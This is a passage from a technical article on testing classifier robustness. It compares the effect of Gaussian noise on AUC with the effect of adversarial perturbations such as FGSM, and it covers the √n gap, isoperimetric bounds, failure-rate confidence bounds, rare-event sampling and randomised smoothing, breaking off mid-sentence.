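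For a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 5, the prediction flips in 0.003% of draws at σ = 0.05, 2.3% at σ = 0.1 and 16% at σ = 0.2. Flips are very rare until the noise typically changes the output by a sizeable fraction of the margin, and then they quickly become common.

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) relate the noise scale σ to the distance from an input to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier, they prove that the σ at which 1% of noisy copies cross the boundary is between 0.33 and 1.1 times that distance. The normal distribution gives the exact value, 0.43 times the distance.

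The AUC has no decision boundary, but the same reasoning applies to pairs of one positive and one negative input. If the positive outscores the negative by m, and the gradients at the two inputs are g₊ and g₋, the positive scores higher after noise of scale σ with probability Φ(m/(σ√(‖g₊‖² + ‖g₋‖²))). The AUC is the average of this probability over all pairs. Pairs that start in the wrong order have a negative m, and noise sometimes corrects them.

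If most pairs have a similar m, noise starts to misrank them at about the same σ, and the AUC drops suddenly. Suppose every positive has a clean score of 1, every negative has a clean score of 0, and all gradients have length 5. The AUC is 1.000 at σ = 0.025, 0.998 at σ = 0.05, 0.921 at σ = 0.1 and 0.760 at σ = 0.2. A tester who saw a loss of 0.002 at σ = 0.05 and expected it to quadruple when σ doubles would predict a loss of about 0.01 at σ = 0.1, but the actual loss is 0.079. A high clean AUC and a very small loss at low noise therefore don't show that the model could handle twice the noise.

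The linear approximation gets worse as σ grows, because noisy inputs land further from the point where the tester calculated the gradient. Han and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error for a boundary with quadratic curvature. The bound grows with σ and with the size of the curvature relative to the gradient, and is zero for a linear boundary.

### Shifts from curvature and saturation

Curvature moves the average score as well as spreading the scores out. The next term in the expansion is ½ξᵀHξ, where H is the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives. Averaging over the noise gives a shift of

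(σ²/2) · trace(H).

The trace is the sum of the score's second derivatives with respect to each feature, so small curvatures can add up across thousands of features. If each of the 3,072 features in a CIFAR-10 image has a second derivative of 0.01, noise with σ = 0.1 raises the score by 0.15 on average.

Shifting every input's score by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged. The AUC changes if the shift moves the classes closer together or further apart, or reorders inputs within them. This change also grows in proportion to σ² at first. If noise raises the positives' scores more than the negatives', the AUC can initially rise slightly.

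Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere and the trace formula predicts no shift. Noise still causes one by pushing inputs across the kinks. Alfadly and colleagues use an exact formula for this. If the input to a ReLU unit has mean μ and standard deviation τ, its average output is

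μΦ(μ/τ) + τφ(μ/τ).

A unit at its kink (μ = 0) outputs zero without noise but 0.4τ on average with noise. For a unit at μ = 2τ, the average rises by less than 0.01τ. The shift therefore comes mainly from units within about τ of their kinks. Halving the noise halves the shift for a unit at its kink and roughly halves the share of inputs that put a unit within τ of its kink. The average shift over a varied test set thus falls to about a quarter, so the plot of AUC against noise scale can start flat for ReLU networks too.

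Alfadly and colleagues also describe how a network's confidence falls as σ rises, and treat the rate of this fall as the measure of robustness. But the fall affects the AUC only if it changes the order of the scores.

Saturation makes the curve level off. A unit is saturated when its output hardly changes with its input, as when a sigmoid unit has a very large input. Once noise has saturated many hidden units, more noise adds little to the error in the score, and the AUC can stay above the linear formula's prediction. A sigmoid at the end of the network can't have this effect, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (2021) proves this for any increasing function applied to a linear score.

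### Reading a measured curve

The start of the curve is easiest to judge by plotting the loss in AUC against σ². While the small-noise approximation holds, the loss is cσ², so the points lie on a straight line through zero with slope c. This slope is the most useful number when the real noise is small. The tagger's loss of 0.0009 at σ = 0.01, for example, would be hard to detect with a test set of a few thousand inputs. A tester can instead measure the loss at somewhat larger σ, check that the points still lie on a line, and use the slope to calculate the loss at the smaller σ.

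Many curves also appear to have a knee, where the flat part ends and the fall begins. Its position is partly subjective, because the linear formula gives a smooth curve with no corner, and changing the axes moves the apparent bend. It's clearer to report the σ at which the loss reaches a stated size. By interpolation, the loss reaches 0.01 at about σ = 0.035 for Stein's ordinary tagger and σ = 0.085 for the adversarially trained one. These values can then be compared with the noise expected in real use. A model whose loss becomes serious at ten times that noise has a comfortable margin, while one that fails at 1.5 times that noise might not work with a slightly worse sensor.

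The half-loss σ is the noise scale at which a classifier has lost half of its advantage over guessing, so its AUC is halfway between the clean value and 0.5. It is 0.47 in the linear example, where the AUC has fallen to 0.71, and just above 0.3 for the FSVAE. The half-loss σ is useful for judging when a classifier stops being useful, but not for judging the effect of small noise, and the inputs may be unreadable at much lower noise. The ordinary tagger still had 92% of its advantage at σ = 0.1, so its half-loss σ is above the tested range. The formula gives 0.25, which is probably too low because the formula already overstates the loss at 0.1.

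The curves of two models cross when the one with the higher clean AUC also loses AUC faster. This can happen when a model does better on clean data by using fine detail, which noise destroys first. If both losses are still proportional to σ², with slopes c₁ and c₂, the crossing is at

σ = √((AUC₁(0) − AUC₂(0)) / (c₁ − c₂)).

Without noise, the ordinary tagger's AUC is 0.0002 higher than that of the adversarially trained tagger. Their AUCs fall with σ² at slopes of about 9 and 1.2, respectively, so the curves should cross near σ = 0.005. Stein measured an AUC of 0.9470 for both taggers at that σ.

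The AUC curves of one model at different stages of training can also cross. After 10 epochs, the ordinary tagger had a clean AUC of 0.9424, which fell by only about 0.0001 at σ = 0.01. If the drops in AUC keep growing with σ², this early version would overtake the final one at about σ = 0.025. The best time to stop training may therefore depend on how much noise the classifier's inputs will contain.

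## Why random noise misses adversarial perturbations

Suppose a linear score has 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1, and an input scores 1 above the threshold. Lowering every feature by 0.1 lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which brings it to the threshold. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes each feature by about as much, but it raises some and lowers others, so most of the changes cancel and the error in the score has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Reaching the threshold would take a ten-standard-deviation error, which happens about once in 10²³ draws, so a noise test would almost certainly miss this problem. The gap between the effect of coordinated changes and the effect of noise widens as the number of features grows.

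### How far each change moves the score

For a linear score with weights w₁ to wₙ, an FGSM step moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction, so the score changes by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ε‖w‖₁. The error from noise has standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, as in the last section, where ‖w‖₂ was written ‖w‖.

When σ = ε, the adversarial step changes the score by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as much as a typical draw of noise does. This ratio is 1 if the score uses only one feature, and √n if all n weights have the same size. If the weights are random draws from a normal distribution, the ratio is about 0.8√n, or 44 for the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image.

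FGSM is the most harmful change to a linear score when no feature may move by more than ε. If the limit applies to the total length of the change instead, the most harmful change is proportional to the weights, so features with larger weights move further. If this change has the typical length of noise, σ√n, it moves the score by σ√n‖w‖₂, which is √n times the standard deviation of the score under noise, whatever the weights are. Franceschi and colleagues show that, under these two changes, an input whose score is f away from the threshold reaches it when every feature moves by |f|/‖w‖₁ or when the input moves a total length of |f|/‖w‖₂.

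### Pushing the classes together

The AUC depends on direction in another way too. Noise leaves the class means of a linear score where they were, but FGSM uses the true class, so it lowers the positives' scores and raises the negatives'. For a linear score, the gap between the class means shrinks from Δ to Δ − 2ε‖w‖₁, and with normally distributed scores the AUC becomes

AUC(ε) = Φ((Δ − 2ε‖w‖₁) / √(s₀² + s₁²)).

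For small ε, the loss in AUC from an adversarial perturbation is proportional to ε, whereas the loss from noise is proportional to σ². Halving both ε and σ therefore doubles the ratio of the adversarial loss to the noise loss. The next table uses the two-feature example from the last section, with weights 3 and 4, so ‖w‖₁ = 7 and ‖w‖₂ = 5.

| σ or ε | AUC with noise | AUC with FGSM | Ratio of the losses |
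|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 | 0.921 | – |
| 0.025 | 0.920 | 0.878 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 0.915 | 0.821 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.897 | 0.664 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.841 | 0.286 | 8 |

With only two features, an FGSM step moves the score 1.4 times as far as a typical draw of noise. At the smallest perturbation size, it still lowers AUC 27 times as much, almost entirely because it pushes the two classes towards each other. High-dimensional inputs make the difference between FGSM and noise larger, but it can also occur with few features.

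The control suggested for the jet tagger, which moves each feature up or down by exactly ε at random, would do about as little harm as Gaussian noise. For a linear score, the change it causes also has mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂.

### Checking the formulas on the jet tagger

If the tagger's score were linear, Φ⁻¹(AUC) would fall in a straight line as ε grows. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so the clean AUC of 0.9473 becomes 1.619. This new calculation converts the FGSM results given earlier.

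| ε | Ordinary tagger: fall in Φ⁻¹(AUC) | Fall divided by ε | Adversarially trained tagger: fall in Φ⁻¹(AUC) | Fall divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.189 | 38 | 0.045 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.370 | 37 | 0.090 | 9.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.163 | 23 | 0.458 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.565 | 16 | 0.908 | 9.1 |

For the ordinary tagger, the fall nearly doubles when ε doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, as the formula predicts. Larger steps do less damage than predicted, probably because the gradient at the original jet is a poor guide that far away. For the adversarially trained tagger, the fall is linear in ε over the whole range, which is more evidence that adversarial training made the network smoother.

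The slopes also give a rough value for ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. In units of √(s₀² + s₁²), a slope of 37 means that ‖w‖₁ is 18.5. The noise results gave R = 100σ², so ‖w‖₂ is about 7.1 in the same units. The ratio is about 2.6, well below the maximum of √67 = 8.2 for 67 features, or 7.9 for the 62 that the tests could change. A linear score that used about seven features equally would have the same ratio. The ratio for a typical jet is probably higher than 2.6, because the noise result depends on the average squared gradient, and the most sensitive jets contribute most to that average.

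At 0.01, FGSM lowered the ordinary tagger's AUC 59 times as much as noise did. If ‖w‖₁ equaled ‖w‖₂, the formula would give a loss of 0.017, or 19 times the loss from noise. The consistent direction of the step therefore accounts for a factor of about 19, and the larger ‖w‖₁ accounts for the remaining factor of three.

For the adversarially trained tagger, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.7. Adversarial training made the score about four times less sensitive to FGSM but only 2.7 times less sensitive to noise, so a noise test understates how much the training helped against FGSM. The difference makes sense because FGSM training penalises a large ‖w‖₁ directly.

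### The √n gap in deep networks

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compare the length of the shortest change that alters the predicted class with the distance the input must move along a random line before its class changes. For a linear classifier, they prove that the second distance is of the order of √n times the first, with high probability. When the input dimension n is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path, so only about 1/√n of the movement brings the input closer to the boundary. A deep network has no single weight vector defining its boundary, but they show that a gap of about √n remains if the boundary is flat enough.

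Fawzi and colleagues extend this to curved boundaries by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. The boundary counts as flat enough if the smallest ball's radius is much larger than the input's distance from the boundary. For a single random line, the proof requires a radius of at least 5n times that distance, which is over 750,000 times for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Because this radius is hard to estimate in real networks, they looked at two-dimensional slices instead, and found the boundaries almost flat except where boundaries with different classes met.

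Their theorem also covers an attacker who can search for the best combination of m random directions. The required length is then about √(n/m) times the shortest distance. They tested this on four networks, with 1,000 samples for each, using small images of digits and objects as well as large photographs. When m was between a hundredth and a quarter of n, the measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones.

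An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions would therefore need a change only ten times as long as the shortest one that fools the classifier, which may still be invisible in a photograph. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. Their search found a combination that was too faint to see but made the network call the image a pineapple. A change can be mostly random and still be dangerous if someone searches the remaining possibilities, which a noise test doesn't do.

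Franceschi and colleagues give better evidence for single random directions. They measured how much uniform noise it took to change the predicted class in 1.5% of draws, and compared it with the smallest adversarial change. For noise drawn uniformly from a fixed range in each feature, the gap in their theory is proportional to ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the same ratio as above. The theory assumes that the decision boundary lies between two parallel planes near the point closest to the input, which allows for the kinks in ReLU networks.

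Franceschi and colleagues estimated the theory's one unknown constant from a linear classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They used the same constant to predict how much noise VGG-19, a deep network, would tolerate on 200 ImageNet photographs. The predictions were accurate for several types of noise, even though the constant came from a much simpler classifier and a different dataset.

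In a further experiment, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the brightest pixels of 30,000 photographs. The gap usually fell between ½√n and 2√n, as they expected, but the rule began to fail in images with many white pixels, where the gap was larger. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their connection with the network's decision isn't random. The √n rule applies to noise whose direction is unrelated to the features the network uses.

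*Robustness of classifiers* presents the √n gap as good news, since a classifier can tolerate a lot of noise even on inputs very close to its boundary. For the same reason, a good result on a noise test does not show that the inputs are far from the boundary.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for linear regression with normally distributed features. A model's loss under random perturbations, excluding a small share ρ of the worst ones, approaches its loss on clean data as the number of features grows, for any ρ above zero. Its loss under adversarial perturbations stays higher however many features there are. A typical random change of fixed length moves the prediction less as the number of features grows, while an adversary can still point the whole change in the worst direction.

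### Estimating the nearest error from noise

A tester can also use the gap to estimate adversarial robustness from noise results. If a network makes errors under noise, its nearest error is probably much closer to the original input than the noisy inputs are.

Ford and colleagues start with an error set that is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. An input at distance D from the boundary therefore crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ). Solving for D gives

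D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error in 1% of draws, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the clean input, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. With three features, the noise has a typical length of 0.17, so the nearest error is further away than a typical noisy input. With the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. A 1% error rate under clearly visible noise therefore implies an error so close to the original image that a person might not see the difference.

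Ford and colleagues tested the half-space prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some of them trained with noise and one adversarially trained. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noise draws caused errors, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted. Noise augmentation increased the σ that the networks could tolerate more than adversarial training did, but it increased the distance to the nearest error less.

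The search can't prove that it found the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter. The nearest error may also belong to a different class from the errors a tester sees in noise. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were misclassified as one particular breed of dog, so the predicted distance to an error of that type was 0.246. A search for that breed found an error at 0.189, and a search for any wrong class found one at 0.024. The typical length of the noise was about 31.

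Anyone who has saved the scores from every noise draw can make the same estimate for a particular input. Five errors in 100 draws at σ = 0.1 suggest a distance of 1.64 × 0.1 ≈ 0.16. The formula needs each input's error rate at a fixed threshold, which the AUC doesn't provide.

The half-space is also a good approximation for curved boundaries if the noise is small. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves that, under such noise, an input at distance s from a smooth boundary crosses it with probability close to Φ(−s/σ). Adding up these probabilities over all inputs gives a flip rate of about 0.8σ times the density of inputs along the boundary.

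Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of n features rarely flips inputs more than about 2σ from the decision boundary. An attacker who can make changes of the same length as the noise can flip every input within σ√n of the boundary. If inputs are equally dense over that distance, the attacker flips about 2.5√n times as many as the noise does, or roughly 140 times as many with 3,072 features. The density usually changes over such a distance, so this estimate works only for very small σ.

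### A theorem about noisy inputs

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality connects noise to nearby errors whatever the shape of the boundary. If noise hits the error set with probability μ below ½, at least half of the noisy inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. When the error set is a half-space, the median distance from a noisy input to the nearest error equals this bound.

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are therefore within 0.23 of an error, and the general form of the inequality implies that at least 95% are within 0.40. No architecture or training method can exceed these limits without lowering the error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues tested five networks on 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that the distances were already close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distances mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

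The theorem applies to noisy inputs and doesn't guarantee that the clean input is close to an error. Suppose a network misclassifies every image more than 5.71 away from a certain clean CIFAR-10 image and classifies all nearer ones correctly. Noise with σ = 0.1 almost always has a length between 5.3 and 5.8, and it exceeds 5.71 in about 1% of draws. The typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 away from one. Experiments suggest that real networks don't have error sets like this, and the half-space formula for clean inputs depends on that finding.

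### Seeing no errors in noise

The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because noise may almost never hit an error that is very close.

If a flat decision boundary is 5σ away from an input, Gaussian noise crosses it about 3 times in 10 million draws, so a tester who makes 10,000 draws has a 99.7% chance of seeing no errors. With σ = 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 image, the boundary is only 0.05 away, but the noise typically has length 0.55, about eleven times the length of the smallest change that would cause an error.

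Drawing more noise samples improves the test very slowly. Ford and colleagues calculate that, even with σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the half-space formula puts the nearest error more than 5 away. No one can measure such a low rate by sampling. The 95% level that Levene and Harris report has the same limitation, because an adversary looks for the improbable cases it leaves out.

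The scores contain more information than the count of errors. Suppose the input in this example scores 4 above the threshold, and noise with σ = 0.01 makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.8. The threshold is five standard deviations away, so if the score is linear, the nearest error is at a distance of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. A tester can estimate this distance from a few dozen draws without seeing an error. The estimate should use the network's output before any final sigmoid, because a sigmoid squeezes high scores together. A curved boundary may be closer than the estimate, so the estimate can warn of a nearby error but can't rule one out.

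Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, describe a classifier in which random testing found no errors but a directed search did. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then used gradients to search for errors, keeping each point on its original sphere, and found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

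Gilmer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average distance from an input to the nearest error, which depends only on the error rate and the number of dimensions. Their error rate is for new random inputs rather than noisy copies of old ones, but the geometry is similar. For an error rate of 1 in 10 million in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.23, so errors can be extremely rare and still be close to almost every input.

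A simpler network in the same study got worse with training, much as the jet tagger did. Gilmer and colleagues started it from a solution with no errors anywhere, then trained it normally. The average loss kept falling, but the loss on the worst points rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Neither a clean test set nor a noise test measures this worst-case loss.

### Using noise to expose failed defences

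A noise test can still provide evidence against a claim of adversarial robustness. Many published defences appeared to work only because they hid the gradients that attacks rely on. Stein checked the jet tagger for this problem. A noise test doesn't use gradients, so hiding them doesn't affect it. If a defence had moved the decision boundary away from the inputs, the network should usually make fewer errors in noise as well.

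Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise to test several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. The defences included JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, noise removal and random resizing. None improved accuracy under the noise, while a network trained on noise did much better. The developers could have found the problem with this test, which takes very little computation.

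Passing this check is weak evidence that a defence works. Noise augmentation greatly improves accuracy in noise, but Ford and colleagues found that it improved adversarial robustness only moderately. It also leaves many errors on noisy test images. Their network, trained on CIFAR-10 images with added noise of σ = 0.15, correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. By the isoperimetric inequality, many noisy test images must therefore be close to errors.

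### A robust network that fails the noise test

Failing the check isn't conclusive either. Ford and colleagues tested a well-known adversarially trained network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network resists small changes to each pixel better than an ordinary network, but it does worse under most kinds of noise.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
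| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, probability 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise along the 100 main directions of variation, σ = 0.3 | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random shifts of the pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

This is probably because the network learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so a network can turn everything dark into pure black and lose very little information. Suppose it does this for every pixel below 0.3. An attacker limited to changing each pixel by less than 0.3 then can't affect black pixels. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes 16% of them over the threshold, and the network may then treat these as bright.

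A threshold makes the network respond very differently to small and large changes, which breaks the assumption of near-linearity behind the half-space formula. Thresholding suits images that are almost black and white, but it would destroy much of the information in an ordinary photograph. The exception still matters when testing other kinds of data, such as measurements that nearly always take one of two values. If a defence fails to improve results in noise, the tester should investigate further before concluding that it doesn't work.

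### Are errors in noise the cause?

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations and errors in noise come from the same problem, so a single improvement should reduce both. Their experiments on photographs support this, but other work suggests that this shared problem is only part of the explanation.

Gilmer and colleagues found that their limit for spheres does not apply neatly to handwritten digits. They constructed an artificial error set that contained about 1% of MNIST images, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. In principle, a network could therefore become much more robust to adversarial perturbations without making fewer errors on clean images. This result weakens the link between adversarial robustness and clean accuracy more than the link between adversarial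 robustness and noise robustness, because the comparison did not measure errors in noise.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) shows that some vulnerability can come from the data rather than from the classifier's mistakes. If a positive and a negative input are less than 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each by ε can bring both to the same point. Every classifier gets one of them wrong there, including one that makes no errors on clean inputs. Dohmatob uses this overlap to calculate a minimum error under attack for all possible classifiers. This minimum is more relevant to data such as jets, where the classes overlap even without an attack, than to photographs. It doesn't explain invisible perturbations of photographs, since a person can still tell the correct class.

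Untrained networks can also have adversarial perturbations. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves this for convolutional networks with random weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues this line of work. These results make it less likely that a flaw in training is the only cause. The distance to the nearest error in a particular trained network still has to be measured.

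*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a different geometric explanation. It studies a network's perceptual manifold for a class, the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class. If this set extends in very many directions, almost any image will be close to it, including images of other classes. The paper compares ImageNet networks with different levels of adversarial robustness. Averaged over nine classes, the manifolds of the more robust networks had fewer dimensions and were further from images made of random pixels.

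This fits the idea that adversarial robustness depends on how many directions lead to a wrong class. But the comparison uses a few published networks that also differ in design and training, so it can't show that fewer dimensions cause greater robustness. It also measures distances from random images, and the distance from a real photograph to the nearest wrong class may behave differently.

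## What noise samples can guarantee

Random draws can't show that an input has no error nearby, but they can show how often noise causes one. Probabilistic robustness measures this frequency. For one input x with label y, it is the probability that the classifier f gives the right answer after a random change ξ:

PR(x) = P(f(x + ξ) = y).

The value depends on the distribution of ξ, so a reported figure means little unless the distribution is also given. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines robustness slightly differently and requires only that the prediction match the one for the clean input. An input that the classifier always gets wrong in the same way has a robustness of 1 under Zhao's definition and 0 under the formula above. Both definitions apply to decisions, so a tester who works with scores has to fix a threshold first.

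Testers usually report the average of PR(x) over a test set. Adding one draw of noise to each input and measuring accuracy gives an estimate of this average, but it can't show how the failures are distributed across inputs. If 1% of noisy inputs are misclassified, every input might fail in 1% of draws, or 1% of inputs might fail in every draw. If the inputs are X-rays, taking another X-ray would usually correct the mistake in the first case but never in the second.

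Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured both the average and its spread. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and added uniform noise of up to 0.03 to each pixel, on the 0 to 1 scale. Among the images that the network classified correctly without noise, the average robustness was 97.64%. But only 89.82% of these images kept the right answer in at least 99 of 100 draws. The remaining tenth must have failed in 14% to 23% of draws on average. (It's 23% if the other images never failed, and 14% if each of them failed once.)

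Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, prefer the average, which they call tower robustness. They object that a pass mark such as 99% is arbitrary, and that models are hard to compare when researchers choose different marks. The share of inputs that pass also doesn't show how badly the others fail. These are good reasons not to report the pass share alone, but a tester who has saved all the draws can report it alongside the average without more sampling.

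### Bounds from counting failures

A classifier that shows no failures in N independent noise draws can still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N. A thousand draws without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure.

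Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, apply it to a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the 3/n rule for samples above 30, but advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Someone testing a classifier with noise should likewise check that the noise reached the model.

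When some draws fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of getting the observed number of failures or fewer is 5%.

| Failures | 95% upper bound, 100 draws | 95% upper bound, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 1.69% |

With 100 draws per image, the pass shares in *PRBench* are rough estimates. An image with one failure passes the 99% mark, although its true failure rate could be as high as 4.7%. An image that fails in 2% of all possible draws would pass about 40% of the time. Mu and Lim use an exact binomial test, which passes an input only if the Clopper–Pearson bound is below the chosen limit. For a limit of 1%, the test requires 299 draws with no failures, or 473 with one.

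Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a tester who calculates bounds for 1,000 inputs should expect up to 50 to be too low. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 bounds hold, the tester would have to reduce the chance of error for each one to 0.005%. The bound for an input with no failures in 1,000 draws would then rise from 0.3% to 1%.

The bounds apply only to the distribution the draws came from. A thousand draws of N(0, σ²I) on one X-ray bound the failure rate for that X-ray at that σ. One draw on each of 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays bounds the average failure rate across the population they were chosen from, including X-rays the classifier gets wrong without noise. As with the AUC, repeated draws on the same few X-rays don't count as extra X-rays. None of these bounds covers a larger σ or noise that is correlated across features.

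### Finding rare failures

Plain sampling is slow when failures are very rare. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use adaptive multi-level splitting, which replaces one very unlikely event with a chain of fairly likely ones. It needs a number that shows how close an input is to failing, such as the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the right class. The input fails when this number reaches zero. The method works as follows:

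1. Draw 10,000 noisy inputs and keep the tenth that are closest to failing.
2. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that would take it further from failure than the worst input kept.
3. Repeat until at least a tenth of the inputs fail.

Each round before the last multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, and the last multiplies it by the share of inputs that fail. If 40% of the inputs fail after six such rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. The method stops if the estimate falls below a preset minimum, since otherwise it would never finish on an input that can't fail.

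Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had written 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and exact verification had shown that 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed eight even with 10 billion draws. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. Splitting also worked on an image network with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling.

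These experiments used uniform distributions, so the probabilities don't apply to Gaussian noise. The method works with any distribution, and a Gaussian version needs only a different rule for the random moves. For a classifier with a threshold, the distance from failure can be the gap between its score and the threshold.

The result is an estimate, not a confidence bound. It can be biased if the copies don't move far enough from one another, and images with more pixels needed more moves. Webb and colleagues also warn that the method may be unsuitable when someone is trying to fool the network, because the errors an adversary exploits can be rarer than the preset minimum, or even have probability zero.

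### A bound on the error over a test set

Levene and Harris bound the error over a whole test set by θ, the mean squared error that 95% of noise draws stay below. For classifiers, they use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, scaled so that a completely confident mistake counts as 1.

The reasoning behind the 3/N rule also shows how many draws such a bound needs. The chance that 59 draws all fall within the best 95% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A tester can therefore be 95% confident that the highest error in 59 draws is an upper bound on θ. Likewise, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of further draws should have a higher AUC than the lowest of the 59.

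Such a bound covers new noise on the same test inputs but not new inputs, and it gives little information about any single input. Each draw adds noise to every input at once, so on a large test set the random changes in individual errors mostly average out. The 95% level is then only slightly above the average error, even if a few inputs fail almost every time.

Levene and Harris plotted θ divided by the clean error against σ and called the result a robustness curve. They measured σ in units of each feature's standard deviation and raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They then fitted each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used to model growth. The table gives their results when every numeric feature received noise.

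| Dataset | Clean error | σ at which the error doubles |
|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 10.2 | 0.055 |
| Flu vaccination rates in 31 countries | 12.8 | 0.073 |
| Heart disease | 0.106 | above 1 |
| Breast cancer | 0.020 | 0.30 |
| MNIST digits | 0.014 | 0.15 |

The first two are small regression problems, and Levene and Harris tested those networks on the data used to train them. The other three are classification problems with Brier scores.

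Dividing by the clean error makes accurate networks look fragile. The breast cancer network's error doubles at σ = 0.30, while the heart disease network's error hasn't quite doubled at σ = 1. But by the fitted curve, the breast cancer network's Brier score at σ = 1 is about 0.105, as good as the heart disease network's score without noise.

Levene and Harris also rank the datasets with a robustness index, which is harder to defend. They rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which removes the information about how much the error grew. The index ranks the cancer deaths dataset first and heart disease fourth, although the error doubles at σ = 0.055 for cancer deaths and never quite doubles for heart disease. The index shows which curve rises later relative to its own maximum, so it shouldn't guide a choice between models.

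The fitted curves are also unreliable for small noise. For breast cancer, the fitted ratio at σ = 0 is 0.88, though it should be 1 by definition. The fit still explains 99.9% of the variance, because most of the variation comes from larger σ. Someone who expects little noise should use the measured points.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also produce a guarantee against every small perturbation, including adversarial ones, but only for a new classifier built from an existing one (the base classifier). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build this new classifier in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It makes many copies of an input, adds a separate draw of Gaussian noise to each, runs the base classifier on every copy, and returns the most common answer.

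Suppose the base classifier gives the winning answer with probability at least p, where p is above ½. The vote then has the same winner for every input within a distance of

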